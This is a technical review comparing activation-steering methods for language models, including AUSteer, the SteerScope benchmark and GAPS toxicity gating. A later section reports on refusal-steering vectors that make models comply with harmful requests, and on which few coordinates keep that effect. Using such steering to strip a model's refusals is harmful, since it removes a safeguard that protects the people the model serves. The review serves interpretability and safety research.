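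The comparison of promotion with suppression has a similar limitation. To test suppression, Feng and colleagues multiplied the lowest-scoring coordinates by a factor between 0.05 and 0.99. With the best settings, suppression scored 73.36% on BoolQ, 71.6% on COPA and 53.12% on WinoGrande, compared with 75.57%, 82.8% and 53.28% for AUSteer. Feng and colleagues argue that promotion suits language models better because Geva and colleagues found that MLPs mainly work by promoting tokens.

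However, AUSteer doesn't only promote coordinates, since it also gives negative factors to those that are usually lower in good examples. The experiment actually compares large changes to the most discriminative coordinates with modest changes to the least discriminative ones. On WinoGrande, the two approaches' scores differ by only two questions.

### Tuning k and α

The best settings vary widely between tasks and models. Feng and colleagues swept k and α from 1 to 100 and report optimal values of 2 to 100 for k and 8 to 100 for α. One optimal WinoGrande setting steers only two coordinates, with α at 100. Results are more stable within a task. On COPA, accuracy varies by about 1.5% when α is between 20 and 50 and k is between 64 and 100.

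A sweep this large can inflate results if researchers choose settings using the test questions, because some settings will do well on them by luck. Wang, Yang and Peng recommend tuning on a separate validation set for each task. Feng and colleagues don't specify which data they used for the full sweep, but they also ran a full sweep for the competing methods.

Choosing the settings with only 100 validation examples gave an average of 61.03% on LLaMA2-7B-Chat, compared with 61.34% after the full sweep and 59.49% for SADI. The detoxification score fell from 89.24 to 88.49 but remained above SADI's. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on an exhaustive search. This is reassuring, though the result covers only one of the three main models.

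### Whether each unit controls its own tokens

Feng and colleagues argue that coordinates differ in their effects because each one controls its own distribution over output tokens. Their main evidence is the experiment described earlier, in which the model's output converged as they scaled a coordinate by up to 100,000. Normalisation alone would produce this convergence, and a theorem now confirms that scaling practically any direction makes the output converge in the same way.

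Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, consider adding αv to the residual stream, where v is nonzero at every token position. They prove that the logits approach

W_U · norm(v) as α → +∞, and W_U · norm(−v) as α → −∞,

where norm is the final normalisation. In the limit, the prompt has no influence on the output.

The theorem also shows that scaling x_i by a growing positive factor leads to one of two limits, depending on the sign of x_i. The scaling adds a large positive multiple of the coordinate's column if x_i is positive, and a large negative multiple if x_i is negative. With RMSNorm, the logits in one limit are exactly the negatives of those in the other, so the most likely tokens in one are the least likely in the other. Scaling the same coordinate can therefore push the model towards "yes" on one prompt and away from "yes" on another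 where x_i has the opposite sign.

The limit also doesn't show what happens at ordinary strengths. In a simplified model, Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that the probability of most tokens rises with the steering strength, reaches a peak and then falls. They observed the same pattern in real language models. For example, let tokens A, B and C have logits of 0, 3 and 3, and let each unit of steering add 2 to A, 1 to B and nothing to C. The probability of B is 49% without steering, 67% at a strength of 2 and 5% at a strength of 6. It approaches zero in the limit, so from the limit alone we would conclude that steering suppresses B, even though moderate steering makes B more likely.

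Evidence would be more useful if it showed that a coordinate promotes a recognisable set of tokens across many prompts, at the strengths AUSteer uses. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show something similar for whole steering vectors. When they steered strongly towards joy, the likely next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". Feng and colleagues show the top five tokens for three single coordinates on one BoolQ question.

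They also give a mathematical argument that consistent differences between good and bad examples imply a causal effect. It uses a first-order approximation of the logits o:

o⁺ − o⁻ ≈ (∂o/∂x_i) m_ij.

They conclude from this that a positive m_ij tends to favour the good answer, but that depends on the sign of the derivative, which AUSteer never measures. Suppose that raising x_i by 1 lowers the correct answer's lead over the wrong one by 0.3 logits. If x_i is 2 higher in the good example, that difference contributes −0.6 logits to the lead. The coordinate could therefore have a perfect score of 1 and still favour the wrong answer. The approximation also leaves out the terms for every other coordinate, although the two texts differ in those too.

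For the steered model, the first-order change in the correct answer's lead L is

γ_i x_i (∂L/∂x_i).

Its sign depends on all three factors, but the contrastive pairs determine only the sign of γ_i. A backward pass through the model would give the derivative, with some extra computation. Without it, the evidence that the selected coordinates help comes from the accuracy tests, not the scores.

One ablation suggests that the sign of γ_i may not matter much. If the paper's description is taken literally, the fixed-strength version gives every selected coordinate the same γ, including those that AUSteer would normally suppress. Average accuracy falls by only 0.92 points. Running the full method with all the signs reversed would settle the question.

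Feng and colleagues report no test in a rotated basis, so their results can't show that the original coordinates are better than other axes.

### Few coordinates can still mean a large change

Feng and colleagues describe AUSteer as less intrusive than other methods because it steers fewer coordinates. Changing fewer coordinates can still move an activation far. If all 4,096 coordinates of an MLP output have the same size a, the vector's length is 64a. Multiplying one coordinate by 41 changes the vector by 40a, which is 63% of its length, and turns it by 32 degrees. A steering vector of length 40a, spread evenly over all coordinates, would change each by only 0.63a.

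The effect is much larger in a head output with 128 coordinates. The original vector has length 11.3a, so changing one coordinate by 40a moves the vector by 3.5 times its original length and turns it by 70 degrees. Real coordinates vary in size, so the actual figures will differ, but steering a single coordinate can change the vector substantially.

Other researchers control for the size of the change. Wang, Xu and colleagues rescaled the vectors from CAA and STA to the same length before comparing them. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) uses the angle as a common measure of strength across steering methods. Feng and colleagues report neither lengths nor angles, so we can't tell whether AUSteer makes a smaller change than CAA or concentrates a larger one in fewer places.

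AUSteer's tests don't show whether steering harms other abilities, because they measure only the task for which the model is being steered. Selecting more specific components doesn't guarantee fewer side effects. In tests by Wang, Xu and colleagues on Gemma 2 9B, STA raised the average safety score from 83.89 to 97.56, and CAA raised it to 95.12. But accuracy on the maths benchmark GSM8K fell from 75.66% to 71.65% with STA, and only to 75.21% with CAA.

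## Other evidence on steering few coordinates

In an independent benchmark, AUSteer had almost no effect. Two other studies got better results from selecting coordinates, but neither compared the model's own axes with rotated ones.

### AUSteer on SteerScope

Yang and colleagues built the benchmark, SteerScope, to measure what steering does to a model besides the intended change. The task is to make Gemma 2 express a given concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. The 500 concepts come from a public list of SAE features. For each concept, the steering methods can learn from 72 contrastive pairs. Each pair contains two responses to the same instruction, only one of which expresses the concept. GPT-4o-mini then rates from 0 to 2 how clearly the steered model expresses the concept.

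Eleven measures cover the side effects. GPT-4o-mini also rates whether the response still addresses the instruction and whether it reads fluently. The other nine come from standard tests of knowledge, language understanding, maths, instruction following, truthfulness, social bias and refusal. Yang and colleagues divide each measure's loss by its range and take the average:

side effect = (1/11) Σ_j (loss_j / range_j).

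A small average loss can hide serious damage to one ability. For example, if fluency falls from 1.9 to 1.5 on its two-point scale and nothing else changes, the normalized loss is 0.2 for fluency but only 0.018 on average.

For the prompt baseline, another language model writes a short instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put it before the user's text. No activation steering method made the model express the concepts more strongly than this prompt did without also causing larger side effects. When the researchers replaced the equal weights on the measures with a million random sets of weights, another method beat the prompt on both counts in fewer than 0.2% of cases. This rose to 8–11% when they concentrated the weights on a few measures.

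However, A-PSR, a version of the gated method PSR that acts on all layers, brought out the concepts more strongly than the prompt did. On the model with 9 billion parameters, it raised the rating by 1.30 points, with an average side effect of 0.12. A prompt also has no strength setting, so steering may be useful to someone who needs a stronger effect and can accept the damage. The task also favors prompting, because these models have had extensive training in following instructions.

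AUSteer's scores are much lower. The table shows changes from the unsteered model on English prompts for 50 of the concepts. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the ratings for concept expression, relevance and fluency, and it is zero if any of the three is zero.

| Method | Concept, Gemma 2 2B | Overall, Gemma 2 2B | Concept, Gemma 2 9B | Overall, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | +0.957 | +0.844 | +1.084 | +1.028 |
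| A-PSR | +1.312 | +0.947 | +1.410 | +1.180 |
| Difference of means | +0.314 | +0.219 | +0.457 | +0.346 |
| Difference of means with shuffled labels | +0.001 | −0.006 | +0.034 | +0.027 |
| AUSteer | −0.008 | −0.011 | −0.009 | −0.012 |

AUSteer did no better than a steering vector computed from shuffled labels. A poor choice of strength is unlikely to be the reason, because Yang and colleagues tried 14 values of α from 1 to 200 and kept the one with the best overall score. Any value that produced readable, relevant text about the concept would have raised that score. In another test, with only 24 labelled examples per concept, AUSteer changed the overall score by −0.017 on the smaller model and by less than 0.001 on the larger one.

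### Why AUSteer may have failed there

SteerScope differs from AUSteer's own tests in several ways that could explain the result. In many of those tests, the model chose between given answers, where a small change in activations can change which answer it picks. On SteerScope, the model has to bring up something that the prompt doesn't mention. AUSteer's multiplication is poorly suited to this because it only scales a coordinate's existing value, in a direction that depends on that value's sign.

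The settings differ too. Feng and colleagues steer up to 100 coordinates of attention head or MLP outputs, chosen from all layers. Yang and colleagues steer exactly 10, apparently all from the residual stream at layer 20.

AUSteer also had much less data for choosing those 10 coordinates, 72 pairs compared with the 1,000 that Feng and colleagues used. An irrelevant coordinate should be higher in the text with the concept in about half the pairs, but the standard deviation of that share is 5.9 percentage points with 72 pairs and 1.6 with 1,000. If all 3,584 coordinates in the stream of Gemma 2 9B were irrelevant and independent, the best would score about 0.72 by chance with 72 pairs. Some of the 10 could have been chosen because of noise.

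The benchmark gives good evidence that AUSteer doesn't work for this task at these settings, but little evidence about whether steering few coordinates is worse than steering many. The difference of means changes the whole stream vector and did much better, but it also adds a fixed amount where AUSteer multiplies, so the number of coordinates may not explain the gap. Spherical steering, which rotates the whole vector towards a target direction, gained only 0.05 and 0.02 in overall score on the two models, so changing every coordinate wasn't enough to succeed either.

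### GAPS: a separate decision for each coordinate

Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, keep the additive steering vector but decide for each coordinate whether to add its entry. They call the coordinates "neurons", although they steer the residual stream. The update is

h → h + α g(h) (m_sep ⊙ m_post(h)) ⊙ v,

where v is the usual difference of means, wanted text minus unwanted text. The number g(h) comes from an existing method that decides at each token whether to steer at all. One such method, CAST, turns steering on when h is sufficiently aligned with a chosen direction. Another, DSAS, uses the output of a trained probe to set the strength. The two masks, m_sep and m_post, contain a 1 for every coordinate that GAPS may change and a 0 for the rest.

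The separability gate, m_sep, keeps the coordinates whose values differ reliably between the two kinds of text. Its measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a single coordinate, this is the probability that a random unwanted example has a higher value than a random wanted one. An AUROC of 0.5 means that the coordinate doesn't separate the two sets in this sense. The gate keeps a coordinate if

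|AUROC − 0.5| > 7σ₀, with σ₀ = √((N₁ + N₂ + 1) / (12 N₁ N₂)),

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of examples of each kind and σ₀ is the standard deviation to expect from chance alone.

To count as separable, a coordinate needs an AUROC below 0.39 or above 0.61 with 700 examples of each kind, and below 0.46 or above 0.54 with the 5,000 of each kind in the toxicity experiment. A coordinate with an AUROC of 0.55 would therefore count as separable in that experiment, although it is barely better than chance at telling toxic text from non-toxic text. Fereidouni and colleagues don't report how many coordinates count as separable, so GAPS may change far more of them than AUSteer does.

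For each coordinate, GAPS fits one normal distribution to its values in unwanted text and another to its values in wanted text. The posterior gate, m_post, allows steering only if the coordinate's current value is more likely under the unwanted distribution.

Suppose that a coordinate averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in non-toxic text, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. Its AUROC is 0.92, so it passes the separability gate. If its value at the current token is 1.4, the density is 0.333 under the toxic distribution and 0.150 under the non-toxic one. With equal prior odds, the probability of "toxic" is

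0.333 / (0.333 + 0.150) = 0.69,

so the gate opens. The coordinate's entry in v is 0 − 2 = −2. With α = 0.5 and g(h) = 1, its value falls from 1.4 to 0.4. If the value had been 0.6, the probability of "toxic" would have been 0.31, and GAPS would have left the coordinate alone.

The direction of the push doesn't depend on the sign of the activation, which avoids AUSteer's problem with negative values. But the gate can still open wrongly when the two distributions have different spreads. For example, if the toxic values have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and the non-toxic values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a value of −4 is much more likely under the toxic distribution, so the gate opens. The entry in v is −1, which pushes the coordinate further below both means. This should be rare when the spreads are similar.

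### Toxicity and capability with the gates

Fereidouni and colleagues tested GAPS on Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 1.7B. They took 500 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, sampled 10 continuations of each, and used a classifier to label the results. For every version of the method, they tried a range of steering strengths and reported the lowest toxicity that stayed within two limits. Perplexity on Wikipedia sentences could rise by at most 5%, and the probability of the correct option on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, could fall by at most 3%.

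The table gives the results with DSAS as the token-level method. The MMLU and perplexity columns are for Gemma.

| Version | Toxic, Gemma 3 4B | MMLU | Perplexity | Toxic, Qwen 3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52% | 0.586 | 16.06 | 6.42% |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 0.573 | 15.76 | 4.06% |
| DSAS + separability gate | 2.06% | 0.571 | 16.34 | 3.18% |
| DSAS + posterior gate | 1.26% | 0.572 | 15.29 | 1.86% |
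| DSAS + both gates | 0.48% | 0.569 | 16.54 | 2.32% |

Gemma produced 24 toxic continuations out of 5,000 with both gates, and 176 with DSAS alone. This was the best result among the four combinations of model and token-level method. In the other three, the gates reduced the remaining toxicity by 40% to 43%.

Most of the benefit comes from the posterior gate. It beat the separability gate in seven of eight comparisons, some of which tested keeping concepts such as "baby" or "church" out of the text rather than reducing toxicity. The best version included the posterior gate in all eight. On Qwen with DSAS, adding the separability gate to the posterior gate slightly increased toxicity. Knowing a coordinate's current value thus seems more useful than knowing that its average differs between toxic and non-toxic text.

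Capability losses were within the allowed limit. The version with both gates lowered Gemma's MMLU score by 2.9% and raised perplexity by 3.0%. DSAS alone lowered the MMLU score by 2.2% and perplexity slightly. The posterior gate alone looks like a good compromise, with 1.26% toxicity and the lowest perplexity in the table.

Choosing the best strength from the results reported in the table makes all the steered versions look somewhat better than they would on new prompts. Fereidouni and colleagues also chose the separability threshold of 7 using Gemma with DSAS, the combination with the best result, but this matters less because thresholds from 5 to 9 all gave toxicity between 0.40% and 0.70%.

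The ablation doesn't include a random mask that skips as many coordinates as GAPS does, with its own tuned strength. Skipping some coordinates at each token makes the intervention smaller, which may allow a higher α within the budget, and a random mask would show how much the results depend on which coordinates GAPS skips. The paper does test a "range gate", which steers a coordinate when its value is within 2.5 standard deviations of the toxic mean. Under a normal distribution, that range covers almost 99% of toxic values, so the gate steers most coordinates during toxic text. Toxicity on Gemma with this gate was 3.80%, close to that of DSAS with no gate.

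### Deleting most of a steering vector

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, start with a working steering vector and set more and more of its entries to zero. Their vectors control refusal, so steering in one direction makes a model refuse harmless requests and steering in the opposite direction makes it comply with harmful ones.

To decide which entries to keep, they estimate how strongly each coordinate affects which tokens the steered model predicts. Wherever steering changes the most likely next token, they subtract the old token's logit from the new token's. They then compute the gradient of this difference with respect to each coordinate and average it over many responses and several steering strengths between zero and full.

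A coordinate's estimated contribution is its average gradient multiplied by its entry in the steering vector. Ranking coordinates by contribution can give a different order from ranking them by gradient. For example, a coordinate with an entry of 2 and a gradient of 0.1 contributes 0.2, while one with an entry of 0.1 and a gradient of 1.5 contributes only 0.15, despite its larger gradient. As controls, Cheng and colleagues also kept the largest entries of the vector, or random ones.

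The table shows results for a difference-of-means vector in Llama 3.2 3B.

| Entries kept | Selection | Complied with harmful requests | Refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 (all) | – | 87.2% | 97.0% |
| about 117 | by gradient | 82.7% | 96.5% |
| about 117 | largest | 75.7% | 34.0% |
| about 117 | random | 28.1% | 3.5% |
| 9 | by gradient | 82.7% | 4.5% |
| 9 | largest | 10.9% | 1.0% |
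| 9 | random | 13.1% | 0.5% |
| 0 (no steering) | – | 3.5% | 0.0% |

Keeping only nine of the vector's 3,072 coordinates preserved nearly all of its effect on harmful requests but almost none of its effect on harmless ones. Deleting fewer coordinates, chosen at random, produced the same imbalance. With about a sixth of them left, the model complied with 67.4% of harmful requests but refused only 22% of harmless ones. Causing a refusal seems to take more of the vector than preventing one, at least in this model.

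The nine-coordinate result is also a favourable case. In Gemma 2 2B, a difference-of-means vector that kept fewer than 1% of its entries lost most of its effect in both directions. More typically, Cheng and colleagues could delete about 85% of the entries in Gemma 2 2B, 88% in Qwen 3 8B and 96% in Llama 3.2 3B while keeping most of the effect. That still leaves more than 100 coordinates in each model.

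### Shared coordinates and side effects

Cheng and colleagues also trained refusal vectors in two other ways, one by predicting the wanted responses and one by comparing wanted with unwanted responses. The full vectors were not very similar, with cosines between 0.10 and 0.42. But after deletion by gradient, the coordinates left in any two vectors overlapped more than expected by chance. The overlap was statistically significant at every level of deletion, and highly significant when between 20% and 95% of the entries were deleted.

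They conclude that different methods converge on a small shared subspace, but ranking coordinates by gradient weakens this conclusion. A gradient describes how the model responds to a coordinate, regardless of the size of the vector's entry. All the vectors acted at the same layer of the same model, so we should expect many of the same coordinates to rank highly even if the vectors had little in common. Comparing the largest entries of the original vectors would better test what they share.

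Side effects got worse as the vectors got sparser. The table gives perplexity on a general collection of text for the difference-of-means vectors.

| Model | No steering | Full vector | Sparsest vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 12.84 | 17.63 | 21.33 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.99 | 15.79 | 20.89 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 9.45 | 11.45 | 16.10 |

In all three models, perplexity was higher with the sparsest vector (nine entries in Llama) than with the full one, even though setting entries to zero makes a vector shorter. This means that the deleted entries had been offsetting some of the damage from the others. It is direct evidence that steering fewer coordinates is not automatically less intrusive. On a set of ordinary instructions, the increase from the full to the sparsest vector almost disappeared in Gemma and was small in Llama, but in Qwen perplexity rose from 8.78 to 14.32.

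### Meaningful axes or a few influential ones

The model's output is unusually sensitive to the nine coordinates. They are not the nine largest entries of the steering vector, because keeping only those entries removed almost all of the effect. The sensitivity may have little to do with refusal. If small changes to a coordinate affect many of the model's predictions, the coordinate will rank highly for refusal, but changing it will also make other predictions worse, which would fit the rise in perplexity on general text. Cheng and colleagues don't report whether the nine include any of the outlier coordinates known from other research.

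If we rotated the residual stream of Llama 3.2 3B at random, the gradients and the vector's entries would both be roughly normally distributed. By a rough calculation, the nine coordinates with the largest gradients would then account for only about 3% of the vector's total contribution to the logit difference. So if nine of the original coordinates can preserve most of a behaviour, the influence is probably more concentrated along the original axes than along random ones.

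But compliance doesn't rise in proportion to that contribution. When Cheng and colleagues kept about 20 random entries, or 0.7% of the vector, Llama complied with 37.7% of harmful requests, more than when they kept 117. Some random selections may have included an influential coordinate that others missed, or the full vector may be much stronger than necessary. Only repeating the deletion in rotated bases would show how much the original axes contribute.

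None of the three studies includes such a comparison. Their controls, such as shuffled labels and random deletion, leave the axes as they are.

GAPS would be particularly easy to test. Without its two gates, it adds the same vector v in every basis, so any difference after a rotation would have to come from the gates. If the rotation points the first axis along v, every other entry of v is zero, and GAPS adds either all of v or none of it at each token, as CAST does. Its advantage over CAST and DSAS must therefore come from spreading v over many coordinates and gating each one separately. Random axes would also spread v, so they might work just as well.
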